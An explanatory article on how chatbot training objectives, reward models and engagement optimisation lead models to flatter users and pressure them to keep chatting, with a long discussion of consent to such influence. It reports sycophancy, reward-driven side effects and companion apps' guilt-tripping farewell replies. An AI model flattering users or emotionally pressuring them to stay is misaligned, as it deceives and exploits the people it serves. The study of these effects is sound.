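# Influence on users from AI training objectives, and whether users can consent to it

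## How a training objective can shape what a model does to its users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Companies train these models to score well on some measure, called the training objective. For a chatbot, the measure often depends on how people react, such as which of two replies a rater prefers, whether a user taps a thumbs-up, or whether the user writes back. This training can lead a model to influence its users, because some kinds of influence raise the score. Sometimes the company wants this influence, but sometimes nobody chose it and the company finds out after release. Whether users can consent to it depends partly on what anyone could have told them about it, which depends on how the training works.

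### Post-training and reward signals

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can write, but it is a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a pre-trained model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling statute. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant.

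OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Engineers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on example answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model prompts, score its responses, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. Changing the weights changes the resulting model.

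A program can check whether code passes its tests, but people have to judge whether a letter of condolence is any good, and they are too slow to score every response that training produces. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgments. Usually, raters see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and its training adjusts the scores until the gap between them matches how often raters pick one reply over the other. If the gap is d, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as the gap widens. Lambert describes the score as a proxy that at best correlates with how useful the chatbot is to its users.

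A developer can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates N candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. What users see still shifts towards replies the reward model scores highly.

### A worked example

Suppose a user pastes a business plan into a chatbot and says it is ready to show the bank. The model could point out that the plan leaves out rent and would lose money in its first year, or it could congratulate the user on an impressive plan that any bank would be glad to fund. Raters comparing the two replies pick the flattering one 55% of the time. Before training on these comparisons, the model gives each reply half the time.

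If raters prefer a flattering reply to an accurate one 55% of the time, the score gap that fits their preference is only about 0.2. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses idealised training, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score). Here β measures how strongly training favours a high score over staying close to the starting model. If the starting model gives both replies equally often, training with β at 1 makes it give the flattering one 55% of the time, matching the raters. This rises to 73% with β at 5 and 88% with β at 10. Best-of-N selection generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so the size of the gap doesn't matter. The user gets the accurate reply only if every candidate is accurate, so with four candidates the user gets the flattering reply 15 times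 in 16.

Almost half of the raters in this example preferred the reply about the rent, but the trained model almost never gives it. A user who would also prefer that reply gets praise instead, because other people's choices determined the score.

Real reward models do favour replies that agree with a user's mistake, though not on most questions. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a sign that the user held a mistaken belief. For each question, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The result of selection also depends on how often the model flatters users beforehand. If the model in the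 example had flattered only one user in a hundred, best-of-four selection would raise that to about four in a hundred. The mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, and the test used questions with answers that a rater could look up. Raters can't look up whether a business plan is impressive, so flattery is probably more likely to score well in such cases.

### Why scoring reactions rewards influence

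Developers use people's reactions in training because better answers usually get better reactions. But praise, agreement and a confident tone can also get better reactions, and a measure that records only the reaction gives them the same credit. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes this in terms of incentives. When a system's reward depends on what people do, and the system can easily change what they do, changing it will often increase the reward. A system with little power over people has little such incentive, so the problem should grow as models become more persuasive. "Incentive" here describes the training set-up and does not imply that the model wants anything.

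Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of its Meta AI chatbot would tap a heart, the "Love" reaction, on a given response (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). It chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Meta then trained three versions of the chatbot, keeping the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and setting the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test on users, with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and by 28% at the highest, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

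The same training also made the chatbot say goodbye more often, which nobody had asked for. Users tend to tap the heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. At the highest weight, the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one example the chatbot answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. The paper's introduction says that helpfulness and safety held up, but the helpfulness score fell by 16% at the highest weight and 4% at the middle weight. The results show that a modest weight on one reaction changed how a chatbot in a working product treated people, in ways its makers did not choose, though they don't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

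Users' own ratings may be a riskier signal than those of hired raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since that person is most likely to share any mistake in the prompt. They did not test this, but users who tap a heart or a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts. People may also reward things they would not ask for. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when describing what they expect of AI, and warns that what people say they want may differ from what they prefer in use.

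### Trained and instructed influence

Trained influence comes from the training objective. A developer may choose an objective to influence users, for instance by training for longer conversations, but training may also produce an influence that nobody intended, as it did with Meta's goodbyes. Instructed influence comes from instructions given to a model that is already trained, as when the developer, or a business that has licensed the model, tells it to promote a product.

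Whoever wrote the instruction can show it to users or delete it. A trained influence is spread through the model's parameters, and the developer may not know it is there and so cannot tell users about it. Han and colleagues identified the effects of their training by running a sentiment classifier and reading responses, but they concede that this method does not scale and misses subtler changes.

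The line between a deliberate aim and a side effect is not always clear. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper on chatbots, lists several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, based on the aims of its designers or users, the purpose of the product, or effects that someone could have foreseen. Under the last approach, a company can't excuse an effect as unintended once it has seen it. A developer who sees that hearts reward goodbyes and releases the model anyway has chosen to accept that effect.

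Many experiments use instructions to shape a chatbot's behavior because they are cheap and easy to control. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), for example, compares a chatbot told to support the user's views with one told to stay impartial and, in two of its studies, one told to challenge them. The instructions on tone and format were identical. This is a good way to isolate how affirmation affects people, but it is not evidence that any company's training objective would produce such a chatbot. Several experiments in later sections also rely on instructions, so they help show what effects an influence has but not where it comes from.

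### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Here, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices by offering reasons they can inspect and reject. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls this rational persuasion and uses "persuasion" for a wider category that includes manipulation. A study of "AI persuasion" in this wider sense may count misleading claims as well as good arguments.

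Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) describes two main accounts, one treating manipulation as trickery and the other as pressure short of coercion, and notes that each fits only some of the clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure among tactics that could reasonably count as manipulation.

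Whether manipulation must be covert is disputed, and the answer matters a great deal for disclosure. An influential definition, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, requires covertness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips work on people who can see what is happening. If manipulation must be covert, telling users about it ends it by definition, but if guilt trips count, a fully informed user can still be manipulated. The working definition above leaves covertness out for this reason.

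It also leaves out intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses a test under which a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This test separates purposeful from incidental manipulation, but a habit of flattery left over from training might well not count as intent, even though its effect on the user would be the same. Real conversations also mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

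Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers on the subject and surveys 106 experts. Of the experts, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. Most counted open flattery as sycophantic, but they were split over softened feedback and avoidance of criticism. Of the papers, 44 cover models that openly give in to a user's factual error, and only one covers models that quietly lower their standards to suit the user. Rankings also depend on the behaviour tested. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on another based on personal advice. A company's statement that it has reduced sycophancy therefore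 means little unless it names the behaviour it measured.

Sycophancy and manipulation overlap, but they are not the same. If a user is about to borrow money for a business plan that leaves out rent, praising the plan is sycophantic and also misrepresents it to the user. A gentle reply that mentions the missing rent deceives nobody, though some experts would still call its gentleness sycophantic.

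Suppose the company posts a notice that it trains the chatbot on users' ratings and that this can make the chatbot flatter them. A user who reads and understands the notice is informed, but she has not agreed to the influence by reading about it. She may dislike the flattery and have no other version to switch to, and acceptance requires a real option to refuse. If she gives a flattering reply a heart, that doesn't establish that she accepts the influence, because the flattery helped to produce the heart. Judging whether users consented therefore requires asking what they knew about the influence, whether they could have refused it, and whether they accepted it.

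## What it takes to consent to being influenced

Consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise wrong you. If you agree to lend a friend your car, she no longer has a duty to leave it alone. As Renzo notes in *Defective Normative Powers* (2022), taking it could still be wrong, for example if her trip hardly matters and you will be without a car for days. Philosophers have developed the theory of consent mostly for surgery, drugs and medical research. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025), in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, observe that philosophers discuss consent to interventions on the mind much less often.

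### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid if it actually gives permission. On the usual view, the person must be capable of deciding for themselves, agree voluntarily, and understand what they are agreeing to.

Manipulation can make an agreement less than voluntary. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp with Nancy King, describes informed consent as an autonomous act by which a patient or research participant authorises a professional to do something. If a doctor has manipulated a patient, the patient may sign the form without acting autonomously, and the signature then authorises nothing. In one of their examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with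 the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation, somewhere between persuasion and coercion, although the doctor has hidden nothing.

Sarah Buss, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, argues that manipulation doesn't defeat autonomy, because the person manipulated still makes a choice. She adds that people would not rationally want to rule manipulation out, since courtship involves a good deal of it. One reply is that people acting on false information are worse at getting what they want, even if the choice is their own. This reply works well for deception, but less well for the doctor in the example, whose patient knew all the facts.

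Philosophers also disagree about how much a person must understand to consent. Faden and Beauchamp hold that the person must understand every fact that would sway the decision. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, Millum and Bromwich (2018) argue that a person needs to know only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to.

To know what you are consenting to, you need to understand the request the same way as the person making it, and your permission extends only as far as that shared understanding. If a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood and he thinks she wants to sketch it, he has not consented to the blood draw. A harder example is a doctor who asks to insert a needle for a muscle biopsy, which takes a much wider needle than a blood test. If the patient took "needle" to mean any medical needle, his consent covers the wide one, even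 if its size shocks him. If he took it to mean the ordinary kind and the doctor meant the wide one, they have not reached an agreement.

Millum and Bromwich test their view on Miguel, a man with advanced lung cancer who agrees to an experimental injection. His doctor tells him about two risks and warns that there may be others. If the injection turns out to have a third risk that no scientist knew about, his consent is still valid, because otherwise nobody could consent to an experimental drug. If the doctor knew about the third risk and didn't tell him, his consent is not valid. Miguel is equally ignorant of the third risk in both cases, so his understanding can't explain the difference. Millum and Bromwich's explanation is that the doctor controlled his decision by withholding something she had reason to think would matter to him.

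The two accounts differ when someone receives the information but doesn't take it in. Faden and Beauchamp hold that the consent is invalid if the missed fact would have changed the decision. Millum and Bromwich hold that it is still valid, although they accept that medical consent procedures also exist to protect patients and help them choose well, which requires more understanding. Their view better fits how people read forms, but it relies heavily on the honesty of whoever is asking. If a company knows its training objective has made a chatbot flatter people and doesn't tell them, they haven't validly consented to the flattery on either account.

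### Being told, understanding, accepting and endorsing

Nora is the user from the earlier example whose business plan leaves out the rent. Suppose the company knows that training on users' ratings has made its chatbot praise weak plans, and it adds a line to its terms of service saying that the assistant adapts its tone to what users like. In a sense, the company has now told Nora about this effect, even if she skims past the line.

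If Nora reads the line, she may still not understand it. Suppose she thinks it is about politeness, while the company means praise for bad plans. By Millum and Bromwich's test, she and the company have agreed on politeness at most. Hospitals have the same problem, even though their procedures are much more careful. Dougherty (2020) writes in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* that patients and research participants regularly fail to understand basic facts that professionals have disclosed to them.

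Suppose the company rewrites the line and Nora understands it. If the chatbot has no plainer setting and her bank takes loan applications only through it, she still hasn't accepted the influence. Showing that she likes encouragement wouldn't establish her consent either. Millum and Bromwich hold that people have to communicate their consent. If someone takes your car because he correctly guesses that you were about to say yes, he has still taken it without permission.

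Suppose Nora can instead choose between a plain setting and an encouraging one at the same price. She picks the encouraging one because she doubts she would finish the plan without it, so this time she has accepted the influence. A year later the business is losing money and she wishes she had picked the plain setting. Her regret doesn't cancel the permission she gave, just as the patient's shock at the size of the needle doesn't cancel his.

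Approval can also come without any of the earlier steps. Suppose the company never told Nora about the flattery, but the praise gave her the nerve to open, the business did well, and she is glad when she finds out. Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, argues that people who learn of a deception afterwards can understand, forgive or tolerate it, but can't consent to it, because they have lost the option of not taking part. Good results don't guarantee approval either. In *Placebo acceptability in chronic pain patients*, researchers asked patients to rate from 0 to 10 how much placebos given secretly or openly would damage their trust. Even where the placebo had brought an improvement, the median was 6 for secret placebos and 2 for open ones. Approval is even weaker evidence if the influence helped to form the preferences behind it. The Blog of the APA's *Consent and the Formation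 of Preferences* (2026) argues that it can be wrong to accept what someone offers out of self-denying preferences, even if they endorse those preferences on reflection.

### Which influences need permission

People routinely change each other's minds without asking. In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey consider whether they should ask first. They start from the claim that nobody can simply choose what to believe. You can choose what evidence to look at, but you can't decide to believe that an operation won't hurt. By the time you have understood an argument, it may already have changed your beliefs, and one changed belief can change many others. The speaker chose when to make the argument and how to word it, and you may never have had a chance to decline.

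Asking for permission to argue also changes beliefs. If a friend asks whether she may argue that you should leave your job, you learn that she thinks there is a case for it. If changing beliefs required permission, she would need permission even to ask, and people would need it to tell stories or voice opinions, until nobody could speak. Stevens and Casey conclude that there is no general duty to ask before arguing. They add that arguments give what they call due notice. A listener who recognises an argument knows that someone is offering reasons, that the reasons may be bad, and that it is time to check them, but a story gives no such warning.

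The notice doesn't always work, because people check arguments less carefully when they already agree with the conclusion, or when they are afraid or distracted. A relative who wants to argue about retirement homes just after your mother has gone into hospital may need to ask first. Stevens and Casey also think people should ask before giving what they call a momentous argument, one that bears directly on someone's identity, worldview or central projects. An argument about God's existence may be momentous for a believer troubled by doubts but not for a comfortable agnostic. The listener is the better judge of whether an argument is momentous, so the speaker should normally stop when asked to. Consent to discuss one topic also doesn't extend to other topics that come up later.

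Chatbots often meet several of these conditions at once. They talk to people who are upset, they can't easily tell which topics matter greatly to which users, and when they are sycophantic, they mostly argue for what the user already thinks. The case for asking is therefore stronger for a chatbot than for most human speakers.

Due notice also fails when the speaker leaves something out. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines someone who argues sincerely and accurately for a view she holds, but deliberately conceals a fact that she expects would mislead her listener into rejecting the view. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. The listener can inspect every reason she gives, but he has not consented to the method, which works only if he doesn't know about it. The charge of manipulation is much harder to sustain when he has good reason to expect a one-sided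 case, as a customer does from a salesperson. He can then decide whether to listen and look elsewhere for the other side. This defence doesn't apply to a chatbot that people treat as a neutral adviser.

### The right that consent would waive

If consent works by waiving a right, someone who consents to manipulation must have a right against it. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is wrong when it infringes one of our rights against interference by other people, and that it is no more wrong for being manipulation. Gibert rejects the explanation most philosophers give, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs or bypasses reasoning.

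On Gibert's account, it is easy to see how consent could help, because people can waive rights. Um's example is poker players, who waive their right not to be deceived about the cards in each other's hands. Bluffing therefore wrongs nobody, though hiding a card up a sleeve still wrongs the other players. Nora could similarly waive her right to a frank opinion of her plan and keep her right to correct figures. It is less clear what her consent achieves if manipulation is wrong because it impairs reasoning, since encouragement distorts her view of the plan just as much when she has agreed to it. Even if she used her reasoning to choose the encouraging setting, that defends only the choice, not what follows from it.

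Gibert's view requires every clear case of wrongful manipulation to violate a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it should be a right we already have reason to believe in, which is easy to find for deception but hard to find for nagging. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* proposes a broader right, against mental interference. A neuroscientist who secretly alters your beliefs by stimulating your brain wrongs you even if the new beliefs are neither false nor irrational, although on some definitions she has not manipulated you. *Manipulation in Work and Play* objects that Gibert's counterexamples to the usual view come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people already dispute whether manipulative tactics are acceptable.

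I would put more weight on the limits of any waiver.

Nora can waive only her own rights, so her consent doesn't cover a business partner who invests their savings because the chatbot praised the plan.

### Influence that people agree to in advance

People go to therapists to have their beliefs and habits changed. *How to Strengthen Patients' Meaning Response by an Ethical Informed Consent* describes informed consent as the main legal and moral basis for psychotherapy, as it is for physical medicine. A runner can likewise consent to a coach nagging her out of bed at six in the morning, even though philosophers list nagging as a manipulation tactic. She asked for the nagging, knows its purpose, and can fire the coach.

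In placebo research, participants can even agree to be deceived. In one design, researchers tell half the participants that they are getting a drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo, then give some people in each half the drug and the rest the placebo. Comparing the four groups separates the effect of the drug from the effect of expecting it, but the researchers have to lie to two of the groups. They usually explain this afterwards. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) argues that explaining afterwards can't restore the choice that participants lost.

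They recommend authorised deception instead, which Wendler (1996) called "second order consent" in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*. The consent form states that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and that valid results depend on this. It also states that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate, and that the researchers will explain everything at the end. Participants therefore know that they are being deceived, though not about what, and can choose not to take part.

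Um finds this promising but too vague, and suggests specifying what the deception may be about. For example, researchers could warn people that they may be deceived only about how effective a pill is. Sometimes researchers can avoid lying by saying that the pill is either a drug or sugar and asking whether the person would take it without knowing which. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises practical problems. Participants may try to guess what the researchers have misdescribed, the warning may make them anxious, and a committee can't be sure which details would matter to a particular person.

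Authorised deception shows that people can permit an influence without knowing exactly what it is. But they are unusually well protected, because an independent committee checks the risks and the deception ends at a fixed point. A chatbot company could easily tell users what kind of influence to expect, such as praise for their work, but chatbot use usually has no independent check and no end date.

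### Objections and replies

Some influence works only while people don't know about it, so asking for consent would stop it from working. If Nora knows that a chatbot praises everyone's plans, she will probably discount its praise. But disclosure doesn't always have this effect. In *Placebos without deception reduce self-report and neural measures of emotional distress*, participants read about the placebo effect and then took a saline nasal spray that they knew to be a placebo. It still reduced their distress.

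Miller and colleagues report two experiments on warning people about deception. In the first, researchers falsely told psychology students that they would receive painful electric shocks. Students who had been told beforehand that experiments occasionally involve deception were as anxious as the rest, and their pulse and breathing rates were no different. In the second, 68 students read transcripts of a rape trial, and the researchers misinformed some of them about the verdict. Warning students that they might be misinformed made no difference to how they assigned responsibility. Miller and colleagues caution that psychology students may expect deception anyway, so the results may not carry over to people who trust their source. If disclosure does spoil an influence, and people refuse to agree to it even when it is described only in general terms, their refusal is a reason not to use it.

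A developer may not know what its training objective has taught the model, and then it can't tell users what they would be agreeing to. Miguel's injection suggests that people can still consent to unknown risks if the person asking admits there may be some, so a company could list the effects it has found and warn that there may be more. But in Miguel's case, he knew he was permitting an injection, and only its side effects were uncertain. With trained influence, the influence itself may be unknown. Nora might agree to a warm tone and get a chatbot that also discourages her from showing the plan to anyone else. Her consent covers only the warm tone. The company can rely on that consent only if the chatbot influences her just in the ways the company described, so the company has to test for other effects.

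Ignorance is also a poor excuse for a company that hasn't checked how its chatbot influences users. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) discusses the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend and says they didn't realise they were doing it. The apology sounds odd because people normally think of manipulation as intentional. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron argues that wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation. A company that trains a chatbot for high ratings and never checks how the chatbot earns them fits that description fairly well.

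Influence can also distort the decision to continue. Nora may choose the encouraging setting with a clear head and then keep paying because the chatbot keeps telling her how well she is doing. She can protect that later decision in advance by setting an end date, switching to the plain setting for a week before each renewal, or asking a friend to read the plan. Researchers who use authorised deception take a similar precaution when they promise to explain the deception at the end of the study. Nora's precautions help only against effects she foresees, and they help less if the influence has changed what she wants.

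A user who refuses to be influenced may lose the service. *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* distinguishes compulsion, which makes an alternative impossible, from coercion, which makes it unattractive by worsening its consequences and may invalidate the resulting consent. Losing a benefit is not always a penalty, so a user who must accept flattery or give up a chatbot she relies on is not necessarily coerced, though she may seem to be. A patient who refuses surgery doesn't get the surgery, but this doesn't invalidate the consent of patients who accept it. Similarly, a company that offers a new product on certain terms has not made anyone worse off.

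This reply works for a new user who can choose another chatbot. It is much weaker for someone who has talked to the same companion chatbot every day for a year and would lose it by refusing. It is also weak if the service would work just as well without the influence, because then the company has tied the two together for its own benefit. On Faden, Beauchamp and King's account, pressure can also undermine consent without being coercive, as with the patient who didn't want to upset his doctor. The company could largely answer the objection by offering a plain setting at the same price.

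### Four questions to ask of each case

Whether users consented to an influence depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What did the company or the researchers tell users? Identity disclosure tells them that they are talking to an AI. Intent disclosure tells them what the AI is trying to get them to think or do, and by what method. Leaving out a known effect that users would care about counts heavily against consent.
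2. What could users understand from it? They may read a vague description more narrowly than the company intends, and a description that covers every possible effect gives them nothing definite to agree to.
3. Could they refuse at reasonable cost? This depends on whether they could get the same service without the influence, and on how much they already relied on it.
4. Could they withdraw? A cancel button is not enough if the influence is what stops people from pressing it.

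## Companion chatbots selected for longer conversations

Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. The companies behind them earn money mostly from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so they do better when people chat for longer and come back more often. Chai Research, which runs one of these apps, has been unusually open about how it pursued this. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company picked replies to keep people talking and reports what happened when it tried the method on its users.

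### How Chai picked its replies

Chai began with GPT-J, a publicly available language model, and fine-tuned it on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Instead of paying raters, Chai took its labels from what users did. Its dataset held 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and offered three kinds of label:

- **Whether the user kept talking.** A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one more message. A later version required two, on the theory that the last two replies in a conversation had both helped to end it.
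- **Whether the user asked for another answer.** The app had a button for this, and a reply counted as good if the user didn't press it.
- **Whether the user gave a high rating.** The app asked for a rating of one to four stars on about 5% of replies.

Chai trained a reward model to predict these labels. For most tests, the reward model was a small version of GPT-2, an older language model, and was about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size. It used roughly the last 200 words of the conversation to estimate, for example, the chance that the user would write back. The app then used best-of-N selection, with four candidates for each reply. This selection didn't change the chatbot, but it was still trained influence, because the reward model used to choose the replies had been trained on users' behaviour.

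The labels don't record whether a user wrote back because she was enjoying the story or because she felt bad about leaving. Irvine and colleagues don't report which kinds of reply the reward model scored highly, but a later study of chat logs suggests that flirtation could be one. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. People who flirt with chatbots may chat for longer anyway. But reward models learn from correlations, so one trained on whether users keep talking could score flirtatious replies highly even if flirting doesn't lengthen conversations.

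### What the tests found

Chai ran A/B tests, randomly assigning users to different versions of its chatbot and comparing what they did. Most tests measured average conversation length over about twelve hours. For the most successful reward models, Chai also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days to see how many were still using the chatbot.

The paper's abstract reports that conversations became up to 70% longer and that retention rose by more than 30%. The detailed results support the retention figure, but the largest gain in length from a reward model alone is 51%. Generating sixteen candidate replies instead of four added about 14%. Together, these gains would come to roughly 70%, which may be where the abstract's figure comes from. Chai kept to four candidates because more would have cost more and slowed the replies, and a one-second delay shortened conversations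 by 3%. The paper still has "X%" in place of some results, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

As the training data grew from 62,000 to 24 million examples, each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the trend had not levelled off. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. A company can therefore get better at holding its users' attention just by collecting data from more users.

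One of the thirty-day tests compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most produced the smallest increase in returning users. The paper reports these changes only in relative terms, without the underlying rates. If, without a reward model, 10 in every 100 new users were still active after thirty days, a 30% increase would raise that to 13.

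A 70% increase in average conversation length requires only a small change at each turn. If users have a 10% chance of leaving at every turn, conversations last 10 turns on average, because the average is 1 divided by the chance of leaving. To raise the average to 17 turns, the chance of leaving has to fall to 1/17, or about 5.9%. A user would be unlikely to notice a difference in the replies, but the effect builds up over a conversation, and the share of users still chatting after 50 turns rises from about 0.5% to 4.8%.

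On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai lasted ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% ran past 500 messages and 0.1% past 5,000. Because a few very long conversations can distort the average, Chai counted only those of up to 100 messages. This is statistically reasonable, but it excludes the longest conversations, where any harm from excessive use is most likely to show up. Chai also had a direct financial interest in long conversations, since people who didn't pay could send only 70 messages a day.

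### Why continued use is weak evidence of what people want

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and return more often, so they use conversation length and retention to measure how engaging and entertaining it is. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) why this inference can fail. They describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach.

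Their mathematical model splits a user of an online platform into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The thoughtful self considers whether staying is worthwhile, but it gets to decide only when the impulsive self isn't interested. The model treats the thoughtful self's preferences as what the user really wants, and uses four quantities:

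- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the thoughtful self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls moreishness.

If the user visits the platform at all, the averages are:

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

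Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the part after she has had enough.

In the earlier example, suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.9 and p is 0. The user wants 10 turns on average and gets 10, for a net benefit of 10. The company then changes the chatbot, and conversations lengthen to an average of 17 turns. The chatbot may have become more interesting, raising q to about 0.94 and her net benefit to 17. Or its replies may have become harder to break away from, raising p to 0.875. She then still wants only 10 turns but has 7 more that she doesn't want, and her net benefit falls to 3. Conversations average 17 turns in both cases, so the company can't tell from their length which one occurred.

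If moreishness keeps rising, her conversations lengthen until they average 20 turns, when her benefit is zero. Beyond that, she stops using the app. A company that watches only conversation length would see steady improvement and then suddenly lose her. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so even a well-meaning company can make this mistake if it relies on conversation length.

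The model was designed for feeds of posts and videos, and it doesn't fit chatbots exactly, because a chatbot user has to write something before the next reply arrives. In an extension of the model, having to choose what to watch next interrupts the impulsive self, and having to write a message may do the same. The model also assumes that people stay away if a visit isn't worth it on average, but someone attached to a companion may find it hard to stay away. It is also debatable whether the thoughtful self should always win, since someone who planned an early night but stayed up for a wonderful conversation may not regret it.

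Companies can get better evidence of whether users value longer conversations by asking them how long they meant to stay, or by adding breaks and seeing whether they leave. They can also check whether fewer people choose to use the service when sessions are longer. Chai's thirty-day test comes close to this last check, and its results are mixed. Retention was higher with each of the three reward models than with none, which suggests that users got something out of the selected replies. But the model that increased conversation the most increased retention the least, as one would expect if users didn't value some of the extra conversation.

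### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

People who say goodbye to a chatbot are saying they want to stop, so its reply is a good test of whether the app respects that. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye. They found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations from three chatbots, and the rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations.

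They then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges of messages, the researchers sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's response. They did this 200 times for each app, starting afresh each time so that earlier conversations wouldn't affect the result. Two of the researchers then judged which responses were emotionally manipulative.

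Across five of the apps, 37.4% of responses were manipulative by this measure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, had none. About a third of the manipulative responses suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. Others expressed hurt at being abandoned, demanded an answer, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back, and a few ignored the goodbye.

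Some of these messages are more clearly manipulative than others. A friend might say "You're leaving already?", and some readers wouldn't call it manipulation. A chatbot's claim that it exists solely for the user and needs her to stay is a clearer case, because it gives her a false reason to feel responsible.

The researchers tested whether such responses keep users chatting in an experiment with 1,161 US adults. Participants chatted for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye as instructed. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the app tests. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They sent an average of 0.23 more messages after a plain farewell, and 3.60 when Jessie said there was one more thing to say before they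 went. The averages for the other four messages were between 0.93 and 1.59.

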